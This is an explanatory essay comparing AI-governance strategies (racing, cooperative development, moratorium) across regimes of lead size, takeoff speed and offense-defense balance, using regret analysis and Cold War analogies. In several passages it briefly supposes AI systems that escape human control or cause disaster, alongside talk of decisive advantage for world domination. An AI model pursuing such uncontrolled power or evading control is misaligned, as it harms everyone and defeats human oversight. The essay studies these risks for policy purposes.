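# How AI strategies suited to one strategic situation backfire in another

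## Lead, speed and balance, and what it means for a strategy to backfire

An AI strategy is a plan for getting a company, a country or the whole world safely through the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence. Some strategists want to race ahead of rivals, while others want to halt development or spread the technology so widely that nobody can dominate with it. These plans all depend on guesses about how far ahead the leading developer is, how quickly AI will improve, and whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from it. A plan that is sound under one set of guesses can do serious damage under another. For example, a country that slows its laboratories because it believes it is years ahead has made a bad mistake if its nearest rival is two months behind and does not slow down.

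### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which are very large webs of simple calculations. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers feed the network huge quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. Further rounds of training then refine the result. Since early 2025, developers have improved models more through these later rounds, and by letting them compute for longer before answering, than by making them larger.

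A model's weights cost far more to develop than to copy, and much of AI strategy follows from that. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, specialised staff and computing power, but the resulting weights are stored in a file. Anyone who gets the file and has the hardware to run it can use the model without paying to develop it, so one theft can wipe out an advantage that took years to build. Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can run and modify the model. Researchers and poorer institutions gain a lot from these "open weights", but the developer can never recall them, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored.

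The high cost also explains why so few developers matter. The Safety Report lists twelve language systems as examples. Three are American (from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), five are Chinese (including ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot), and Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland have one each. The American companies lead and the Chinese companies are their main pursuers, so most strategists write with those two countries in mind.

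### How far ahead, how fast, and who gains

The lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current capability. The United States once had a long lead in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an AI developer might come to dominate the world, says that only the Americans had practical bombs and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. The best closed AI models have a short lead over the best open-weight ones, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts at only several months. Leads in past technology races mostly fall between these two or at the short end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined some of these races in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) notes on the relevant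 chapter, gives the gaps he found as a few months to a few years.

How well a leader can protect its lead depends on how the follower is catching up. In *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that Chinese laboratories were closing in on American ones with less computing power. US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of catching up by training on American models, though analysts thought this was not the only explanation. To the extent that the agencies are right, American companies can protect their lead by guarding access to their models. They can do much less about a rival that has become more efficient.

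A lead in months also doesn't measure how much more the leader can do. As a made-up example, suppose that capability on some scale doubles every *d* months and that the follower moves along the same path *L* months behind. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. This is how Bostrom could argue that a project starting just behind the front-runner might still be far inferior when the front-runner reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

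The second variable is takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. This is separate from when human-level AI will arrive, though people often confuse the two. AI could reach human level next year and then improve slowly. In Bostrom's terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano prefers an economic test, in which takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be far faster than current growth, which takes a couple of decades to double the economy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the two tests can give different results, because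 capability might rise sharply inside a laboratory before it affects the wider economy.

Labels for takeoff speed are also used inconsistently. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* predicts a "slow takeoff" for the present kind of AI, meaning months to years, which Bostrom would call moderate. It is safer to give the length of time. Speed would be high, for example, if AI systems took over most AI research and made years of progress in weeks. It would be low if AI systems could do all of that research but were held back by hardware, data and diminishing returns, so that superintelligence took another decade or more. Sarma and colleagues treat both as positions that informed people hold.

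The third variable, the offense-defense balance, is whether a given gain in AI capability helps attackers or defenders more, given equal resources. In one competition that the Safety Report describes, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. If the maker of a web browser runs such an agent before every release, and updates reach all users overnight, each repair protects everybody and the agent helps defenders more. The same agent helps attackers more if the target is the control software of old waterworks, whose operators install a patch every few years. Engineered disease is perhaps the most worrying case for defenders, because they must protect whole populations and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The attacker still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, though, and according to the Safety Report, it is hard to judge how much those obstacles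 still hold people back. The balance may well favor one side in software and the other in biology, so any single value for it is a simplification.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Together, these variables affect whether anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a possibility that figures in much of the debate. Such an advantage is a lead in power large enough to prevail over all rivals combined, whatever they do. Bostrom coined the term, and Grace gives his definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Lead and takeoff speed determine how large the capability gap becomes. Whether that gap is large enough to win depends a good deal on the offense-defense balance, because the leader has not beaten a rival that can still retaliate after the worst possible attack.

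A long lead is therefore not enough. During the American nuclear monopoly, several hawks, including senior military men, argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. It is also doubtful that the monopoly was decisive. A commenter on Grace's notes pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes including willingness in the definition, so that a weapon its owner would never use does not count. Bostrom kept ability and willingness separate, which seems better for thinking about strategy, because rivals have to plan for what a leader could do and can only guess at what it would do.

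Very capable AI also does not automatically give anyone such an advantage. If thousands of companies and governments each run their own copies, AI as a whole may outclass humanity without any single party outclassing the rest.

Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's notes, doubted that a small group could gain a decisive advantage. He argued that new technologies normally spread and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the tool makes up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A reader objected that the team would only need to outproduce the world's militaries. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave it smaller than those militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes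 in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. They disagreed mostly about how likely such a jump is, that is, about takeoff speed.

### Regimes and regret

A strategic regime is a combination of lead size, takeoff speed and offense-defense balance that determines what a strategy will achieve. If each variable is simply high or low, there are eight regimes. This division is crude, but advocates of a strategy tend to consider only one of the eight, its home regime, where they expect it to work. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls the result when experts reason this way "dueling certitudes", meaning contradictory predictions that each follow from a different set of assumptions. He recommends keeping all the possibilities that the evidence allows and asking how each policy would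 do under every one of them.

Regret is a way of scoring the answers. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 while reviewing a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied the rule of choosing whatever has the least bad worst case. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that Savage found Wald's rule too pessimistic and suggested comparing each action with the best one available in the same circumstances. In the notation of Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, where *w*(*c*, *s*) is the welfare that action *c* produces in state *s*:

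regret of *c* in *s* = (the largest *w*(*d*, *s*) among all available actions *d*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)

Cross-regime regret is the payoff of the best available strategy in the actual regime minus the chosen strategy's payoff in that regime. Strategies are the actions here, and regimes are the states.

An example with invented numbers may help. There are two strategies. "Race" means that the leading developer goes as fast as it can, and "halt" means that all countries stop frontier development. In the first regime the leader is two years ahead and takeoff lasts for years, so it can find faults and fix them as it goes. In the second, rivals are three months behind and takeoff lasts for weeks, so nobody has time to test anything. Attack and defence are evenly matched in both. Payoffs run up to 100:

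| Payoff | Long lead, slow takeoff | Short lead, fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 90 | 10 |
| Halt | 40 | 40 |

Halting gives 40 in either column because it leaves the world roughly as it is. To get the regrets, take the best number in each column and subtract each entry from it:

| Regret | Long lead, slow takeoff | Short lead, fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 30 |
| Halt | 50 | 0 |

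With these numbers, halting is the better choice under Wald's rule, because its worst payoff is 40, against 10 for racing. Minimising the maximum regret instead leads to racing, at 30 against 50 for halting. Someone willing to assign a probability *p* to the second regime can compare expected payoffs. Racing's is 90 − 80*p*, which exceeds halting's 40 when *p* is below 62.5%. These results don't amount to an argument for racing, because they depend on the payoffs. Someone who expects a lost race to end in disaster might replace the 10 with −40, which raises racing's maximum regret to 80. Halting then has the smaller maximum regret, and the break-even probability drops to about 38%.

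A strategy's regret depends on which other strategies are available, so adding an option can change the rule's choice even when the rule does not pick that option. Suppose the third strategy is a single international laboratory that does all frontier work, with a payoff of 30 in the first regime, where it concentrates power for no good reason, and 70 in the second. The payoffs of racing and halting stay as they were in the original table, but the maximum regret of racing rises from 30 to 60. The laboratory's maximum regret is also 60 and halting's is still 50, so the rule now favours halting instead of racing. Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Manski is less troubled by it. He answers that if the rule yields a single choice, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some, and that what matters is how the choice affects welfare.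 In AI strategy, anyone who assigns racing a regret of 60 rather than 30 needs to argue that governments could really have set up the laboratory.

### What counts as backfiring

A plan can also fail because it is badly executed. A developer might race in the first regime, where racing is the right strategy, but guard its weights so badly that a rival steals them, and its payoff drops from 90 to, say, 45. The developer needed better security, and halting would have left it no better off. Bad execution can be hard to distinguish from a strategy that doesn't suit the regime. If small teams in some regime could keep working undetected however hard the inspectors worked, any halt there would be incomplete, and the payoff for halting should reflect that.

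In other cases no strategy does well. If takeoff lasts days, a dozen developers are within weeks of one another, and attackers gain from every advance, racing might score 5 and halting 8. The outcome of racing is dreadful, but its regret is only 3. A historian who looked only at the outcome would blame racing for the catastrophe, even though halting would hardly have made it less severe.

A strategy backfires when it does harm because the people who chose it misjudged the regime. Suppose they race competently, believing that they are two years ahead and that takeoff will be slow, when rivals are actually three months behind and takeoff lasts weeks. They get 10 when they could have had 40, even though the evidence may have pointed towards racing. People can also make the opposite error and halt when racing would have yielded 90, but that error is harder to see afterwards. Sarma and colleagues,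 writing about preparation for AI in general, observe that the harms of preparing too little are vivid and easy to attribute, whereas the harms of excessive precaution are diffuse and delayed, because nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. A tally of visible disasters will therefore tend to understate the regret of halting.

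## Attempts to match strategies to situations

Political scientists studied this kind of mistake long before AI strategists did. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis compared two explanations of how states end up at war, now usually called the deterrence model and the spiral model. They lead to opposite advice about how to treat a rival, and following either model's advice does harm if the rival is the kind the other model describes.

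### Threats and concessions

In the deterrence model, a rival wants more than it admits. Suppose it demands a province, which its neighbour hands over to keep the peace. The rival concludes that its threats worked and makes another demand. When the neighbour finally warns that it will stand firm, the rival thinks it is bluffing, goes too far and starts a war. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout on Jervis's book, identifies two misjudgements. The neighbour expected its concession to bring better behaviour, and the rival then expected the neighbour to give way again. A firm refusal at the start might have prevented both.

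In the spiral model, a rival is motivated only by fear for its safety. A threat seems to confirm that fear, so the rival arms. The threatening state knows it has no plans to attack and assumes the rival knows this too, so it sees no innocent reason for the rival to arm and makes stronger threats. Two states with only minor differences can end up fighting this way.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes Secretary of State Acheson at the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Acheson said that the treaty was directed only at armed aggression, and that any country claiming to be its target should remember the Biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning a Soviet complaint was evidence of bad intentions, but a Soviet Union that was merely frightened would have complained too.

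British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. They thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views on what caused the First World War, and they tried to satisfy him. Jervis thinks their policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the existing order. Hitler's Germany did not accept it, and the policy "helped destroy Europe".

| | Rival wants to expand | Rival fears for its safety |
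|---|---|---|
| Threaten | It holds back | It arms, and each side alarms the other further |
| Concede | It demands more and stops believing warnings | It relaxes |

A leader who is unsure about the rival can treat this as a problem of regret. Let *a* be the regret of threatening a frightened rival and *b* the regret of conceding to an aggressor. If *p* is the probability that the rival is an aggressor, the expected regret is (1 − *p*)*a* for threats and *pb* for concessions, so threats are the better choice when

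*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If conceding to an aggressor is three times as bad as threatening a frightened state, the threshold is a 25% chance that the rival is an aggressor, so a leader could reasonably make threats while believing that the rival is probably harmless. If a spiral could end in nuclear war, threatening a frightened state may be as bad as conceding to an aggressor, which raises the threshold to 50%.

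According to the handout, though, some rivals respond well to either treatment and some to neither. Some aggressors don't realise they are aggressors. Concessions may be safer with them, because a state that believes its claims are just is less likely to read a concession as weakness. A concession is riskier if it makes the rival better able to take the next thing it wants. Selling advanced AI chips to calm a rival is arguably a concession of this kind, since the chips also help the rival train stronger models.

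Jervis traced the Cold War argument between the two camps largely to their different views of what the Soviet Union wanted, which did not require them to disagree about how states behave in general. This is somewhat encouraging, because intentions leave some evidence. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, suggests looking for costly signals, and gives Hitler's rearmament as one that Chamberlain should have taken more seriously. It also warns that leaders are prone to misread each other, and so may conciliate when they need to deter or deter when they are already in a spiral.

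### Four worlds of attack and defence

Better information about intentions would not remove the problem entirely, because intentions can change. A government that wants only to keep what it has may fall, and its successor will inherit its weapons. This is one reason for the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, so other countries had to worry about it whatever the British intended. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's work, treats the dilemma as the rational basis of the spiral model. States with compatible aims can end up competing even when they all act rationally.

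Jervis (1978) argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. He offers two tests of this, which can give different results: whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait. The second variable is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor reveals its intentions when it arms.

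| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often find compatible policies |
| Preparations look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; offensive weapons give warning | Doubly stable |

Before 1914, most of Europe's leaders misjudged which cell they were in. Trenches and machine guns had given defence an enormous advantage, but Bismarck's wars had been quick, cheap and decisive, and the leaders assumed the next war would be too. They signed up allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military spending and planned to mobilise first, since both sides thought the first mover would gain a lead the other could not overcome. These preparations suited the doubly dangerous world. Jervis argues that if the leaders had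 understood their own technology, they would have been in the doubly stable world, and in a crisis they would have rushed to their own trenches.

The example fits the theory well, but it is only one, and Jervis admits the theory cannot easily explain how the same powers avoided war in several earlier crises. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) made the stronger general claim that war is far more likely when conquest is easy.

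Correct beliefs can also be more dangerous than mistaken ones. In the 1950s the superpowers relied on bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could destroy. Jervis observes that the decade would have been more dangerous if their leaders had understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

How large a loss a state could survive also matters. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it responds, whereas a vulnerable state has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive even a Soviet lead. The programme's advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. Much of the present argument about racing to build AI is likewise about whether a country could survive a rival's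 lead.

AI probably belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures are hard to tell apart. Attackers and defenders can use the same flaw-finding agent, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is meant for attack or defence. A government that builds one purely to protect its own networks would have trouble proving that purpose. The table's columns depend on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which is much less clear for AI and may differ between biology and software.

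### Three strategies for governing AI

One map made specifically for AI compares three broad strategies, called Cooperative Development, Strategic Advantage and Global Moratorium. Its two main axes are new. The first is alignment difficulty, or how hard it is to make powerful AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The second is the time until transformative AI, meaning systems that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

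Under Cooperative Development, many developers keep working under regulation, and governments and companies try to deploy defensive technology before dangerous capabilities spread. Its supporters expect those capabilities to spread eventually, so they try to lengthen the time between when responsible developers reach a capability and when irresponsible ones do. They include Paul Christiano and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States, perhaps with close allies, takes control of its laboratories, races to build aligned AI first, and then uses its dominance to keep dangerous systems out of other hands. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued for a plan of this kind because he thinks little time remains and the pressure to race is too strong to avoid. Under a Global Moratorium, development above some level of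 capability halts internationally, and governments enforce the halt mainly by controlling computing hardware. The campaign group PauseAI supports a moratorium, and the plan *A Narrow Path* proposes one lasting twenty years.

The three-strategy analysis scores alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At the bottom, current training methods are good enough. In the middle, methods that are still experimental would work. From 8 upwards, researchers need fundamentally new approaches, or the task is impossible. The main verdicts come out roughly like this:

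| Time until transformative AI | Easy alignment | Moderate | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic Advantage; a moratorium if time is extremely short | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative Development | Stronger forms of Cooperative Development, or sometimes Strategic Advantage | Moratorium, especially under 10 years |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |

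The reasoning behind the right-hand column is that if nobody can control the technology, it makes no difference who builds it first, and a race to build it is a "suicide race". The bottom row may be more surprising, but with decades available, researchers might find a safer kind of AI, and a campaign for a halt would use up its political support too early.

A person can move between rows, though, without changing their forecast. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2030 was in the middle row in 2024 and is in the top row now. If that person also thinks alignment is easy, the recommended strategy has changed from cooperation to racing with no new evidence. It may be right to become less patient as the date approaches, but a government that waited until the top row applied would have under five years to take over its laboratories and pull ahead.

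Takeoff speed and the offense-defense balance are secondary factors. Cooperative Development works best with a slow takeoff, because regulation and defensive technology take time to spread, and it may be too weak if attackers gain much more than defenders. Strategic Advantage suits a fast takeoff, in which one project could get far ahead of the others. It also needs enough offensive advantage to put the leader clearly ahead, but not so much that the leader can't control its own technology or keep it from spreading. A moratorium is most attractive when attackers have a lasting advantage. Fear of a fast takeoff is a main reason for wanting a moratorium, but governments need time to negotiate one.

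The analysis treats these variables as correlated with the main axes. For instance, it associates a longer wait for transformative AI with a slower takeoff, because there is more time to cover the distance from today's systems. That inference seems hasty, since AI could improve slowly for twenty years and then suddenly take over its own development. The analysis itself gives a reason to expect something like this after a moratorium. If chips keep improving during the halt, developers could run new algorithms on much faster hardware as soon as it ends, so a longer wait would produce a faster takeoff.

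The analysis gives two explicit warnings about how strategies go wrong, one of which is about seeking Strategic Advantage too early. Suppose that transformative AI is fifteen years away and the United States nationalises its laboratories now. Rival governments notice and start their own programmes, so AI arrives sooner and relations get worse. Yet the United States is no closer to the secure lead that was supposed to justify the race, because its rivals have had years to respond. If transformative AI had been only three years away, a race could not have brought it forward by as many years.

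The other warning is that a failed moratorium may be "much worse than not attempting it at all". A halt that covers only some developers is likely to shrink the lead of the most advanced and cautious ones, since they are the ones that comply. Cooperative Development relies on that lead to allow time to get defences in place, and Strategic Advantage relies on keeping it, so the attempt may damage both alternatives and still leave somebody building dangerous systems. The damage depends on how the halt fails, and would be smaller if the agreement collapsed during negotiation, before anybody had slowed down.

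All these conclusions assume that each strategy is feasible in principle and that the reader has no prior preference among them. Someone who thinks Strategic Advantage would probably lead to war should rate it lower in every situation, though by less where alignment is easy and time is short. The analysis ranks the moratorium as the hardest strategy to bring about but leaves that difficulty out of the comparison, so a result favoring a moratorium in a given situation does not amount to advice to campaign for one.

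### Eight worlds for the United States

Sullivan and Feldman (2026) map possible futures for a narrower audience in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions, each with two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds. The questions are whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period with impressive but uneven abilities, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or planning to imitate American advances and sell them cheaply.

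Two of these worlds make the contrast especially clear. China is racing in both, so American policy differs for other reasons.

| Policy | Superintelligence is possible and hard to copy | AI levels off and is easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Close to that of military programmes | Little return; publishing or widely licensing safe versions may be better |
| Export controls | As tight as the government can enforce | Less benefit, and possible harm |
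| State-led crash programme | A "Manhattan Project 2.0" may be necessary | None proposed; keep pace with China and finance American systems abroad |

In the left-hand world, even a narrow lead in superintelligence could bring lasting economic and military advantages, so it makes sense to accept large sacrifices to get there first and keep rivals out. In the right-hand world, a laboratory that keeps its model secret gains a few months at most before China has something similar, and countries that wanted to build their networks on American AI buy Chinese systems instead because they can't get it. Tight controls on American technology could make this worse. The United States would lose the competition for adoption, which matters more in this world, while protecting a lead it couldn't keep. Publishing openly in the left-hand world would also be a mistake, since it would give away an advantage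 that China might otherwise have been unable to match.

These worlds differ in two respects. If only one changes, so that breakthroughs are easy to copy but superintelligence is still possible and China is still racing, Sullivan and Feldman see little security value in a single national champion, because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. They still want the United States to race, mainly to avoid being exposed while someone else is ahead, and they put much more weight on protecting hospitals, power grids and other targets from AI-enabled attack.

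The case for export controls in this world depends on why copying is easy. If China has developed its own alternative to American computing hardware, controls on chips are nearly useless. If its companies are stealing American models or training their own on those models' answers, controls can still delay them.

If breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is not racing, Sullivan and Feldman think the United States would probably need no Manhattan Project and could pace its own development so that safety work kept up. A crash programme here would resemble the mistake in the spiral model, because American preparations for a determined competitor might persuade a hesitant China to compete. Sullivan and Feldman allow for this kind of influence, since they expect Beijing's decision to depend partly on how fast AI seems to be progressing.

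### Where the two maps disagree

On both maps, the case for a national race is strongest when AI could become extremely powerful and rivals can't quickly catch up. On both, a country also has little chance of monopolising a technology that others can easily copy. The maps divide the problem very differently, so this overlap gives the two conclusions some support, but neither map has an axis for the size of the lead. Sullivan and Feldman ask how easily rivals can catch up, which determines whether a lead will last, but not how large it is today. The three-strategy analysis covers the lead only in its discussion.

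The sharpest disagreement is over a race to build superintelligence when it is hard to copy. Sullivan and Feldman would have the United States compete as hard as it can while working with China to reduce the risk of losing control. They consider an agreement on mutual restraint plausible but fragile. The three-strategy analysis would favour a moratorium in the same race if alignment were very hard and little time remained. Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds don't vary by alignment difficulty, so they don't distinguish a race whose winner can control its AI from one where nobody can. Sullivan and Feldman partly acknowledge this, suggesting that if superintelligence comes within reach, a later version might distinguish between beneficial and dangerous kinds.

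The maps also serve different aims. Sullivan and Feldman want to secure American advantage, along with prosperity and democratic values. The three-strategy analysis puts avoiding human extinction and permanently terrible futures first. A policy that slightly raises both the chance of an American victory and the chance of extinction could therefore be good by the first set of aims and bad by the second, even if everyone agreed on its effects.

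They also differ on what to do under uncertainty. The three-strategy analysis leans towards Cooperative Development, because a government can switch from it to either of the others more easily than it can switch back. Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to make policy for the world they think most likely, then hedge against the worlds where the United States is most exposed, such as a superintelligence race, even if those are improbable. A cautious government following their advice would spend money now on preparing for a race, whereas under the three-strategy analysis it would keep cooperation open as long as possible.

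These verdicts rest on judgment rather than measurement. The table of strategies records its makers' beliefs about alignment and time, and Sullivan and Feldman reason from hypothetical worlds. Nobody has tested either against past cases, and it is hard to see what those cases would be. Both also concentrate on which policy is best in each situation, the largest number in each column of the previous section's payoff table, and give little indication of how much worse the others would be. The best policy is enough for someone who knows which column applies, but anyone unsure needs the other numbers too, because a policy that is second best everywhere may be safer than one that is best in seven worlds and ruinous in the eighth.

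## Racing for a lead

Both maps favour a national race in some situations. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as a country acting mainly to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI here means AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. A racing government avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow those in other countries.

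### The case for winning

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for seeking a lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence could supply billions of automated scientists, each smarter than any human, who could do decades of weapons development in a few years. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 as an example of how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000. If AI compresses a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and a few months might be enough if takeoff is fast enough.

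He expects this advantage to defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile left. His argument depends heavily on this step, because the lead isn't decisive if nuclear deterrence still holds.

Aschenbrenner also thought in 2024 that China could compete. It could make AI chips at perhaps two to three times the American cost for the same performance, it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could steal the key algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories. His deepest fear is a dictatorship that never ends. Dictators have always had to worry about coups and revolts because their soldiers and police might turn on them, a worry that robotic soldiers and police would remove.

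Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead largely for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at the most dangerous point, or move much of its computing power to safety research, while a lead of two months would be too short for either. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for rules against spreading dangerous systems.

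In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI and data-centre companies and a top priority rating for their supplies. The Commission reasoned that whoever leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in The Obsolete Newsletter, called the evidence threadbare. The Commission's key findings describe heavy Chinese investment in AI with mixed success, which is a weaker premise for such a program than a Chinese race to build AGI.

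When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Two weeks later he ruled out cooperating with China on AI because "we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). His executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) attributes the American lead partly to a refusal to impose burdensome regulation. Although he favors racing, he and the companies' leaders also signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

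By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a country that is far ahead in AI has time to spend on safety. The large lead that Trump claims for the US would therefore weaken his case for developing AI at full speed without restrictions.

### What has to be true

Racing suits a situation in which takeoff is fast, the front-runner can turn its lead into a decisive one, and a hostile rival will race whatever anyone else does. Holding back would then only make the rival more likely to win. To be decisive, the lead must overcome nuclear deterrence, so AI has to strengthen attack much more than defence. The leader also has to prevent theft of its model weights and keep control of the AI it builds.

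If all of this holds, the case for racing is strong, as an example from two of its critics shows. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. The government regards Chinese dominance as no better than an AI that nobody controls. Building is then the better choice, although it means accepting a 10% risk of human extinction. Holding back becomes the better choice if the government can reduce the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10% by some other means, such as an agreement. Much of the dispute over racing is about whether it can do so.

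Supporters of racing also argue that researchers can't learn to control very capable AI systems without having such systems to study, and may also need them as research assistants. A country that slows down might therefore gain less safety than it expects, because its safety research would also slow down.

### The same race in a slower world

Suppose instead that takeoff lasts fifteen years and that defenders gain at least as much as attackers. If capability doubles every year and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader is only about 1.4 times as capable. That lead might help it sell software, but it won't enable it to find all of the rival's submarines, and the rival will match the leader's current capability in six months.

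A slow takeoff gives rivals time to react, so the leader can't easily pull further ahead. Rivals can copy published ideas, train on the leader's outputs or steal its weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest thinking of capability as a ladder. A country on rung 30 may well be able to dominate one on rung 15, but that doesn't mean it can dominate one on rung 29, and in a slow takeoff the rival is usually on rung 29.

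The race makes the systems in use less safe and rivals more hostile long before it becomes clear that the lead won't turn into lasting power. In the first few years, the leading laboratories move staff and computing power out of safety work, because that is where they can most easily save time. Rival governments start their own programmes, a risk raised in the three-strategy analysis.

By racing, the country may also have missed the kind of advantage it could really have gained. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power has depended more on how widely a country spreads a general-purpose technology than on whether it invented the technology or led the most advanced industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States did more to spread machine tools and interchangeable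 parts through its factories, helped by its large supply of mechanical engineers, and it became the leading economic power. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because American businesses of all kinds adopted computers more widely.

If AI resembles these technologies, a government that spends its money on ever larger training runs neglects the engineers, teachers and hospital managers who would put AI to use. Ding and Allan Dafoe make a related argument about armies. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise it, a country is unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly, because military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones.

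Ding's cases are few, and they all concern technologies that people took decades to learn to use. AI might do much of the work of its own adoption. Aschenbrenner's robot factories, which build more robot factories, are an extreme example, and in his scenario the country that invents the technology could also be the first to spread it. A country can also pursue both invention and adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June 2026 memorandum describes a drive to speed up adoption in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The trade-off becomes serious when chips, electricity and skilled people are so scarce that using them for frontier development takes them away from everyone else.

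### How much safety a race costs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition reduces precautions. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

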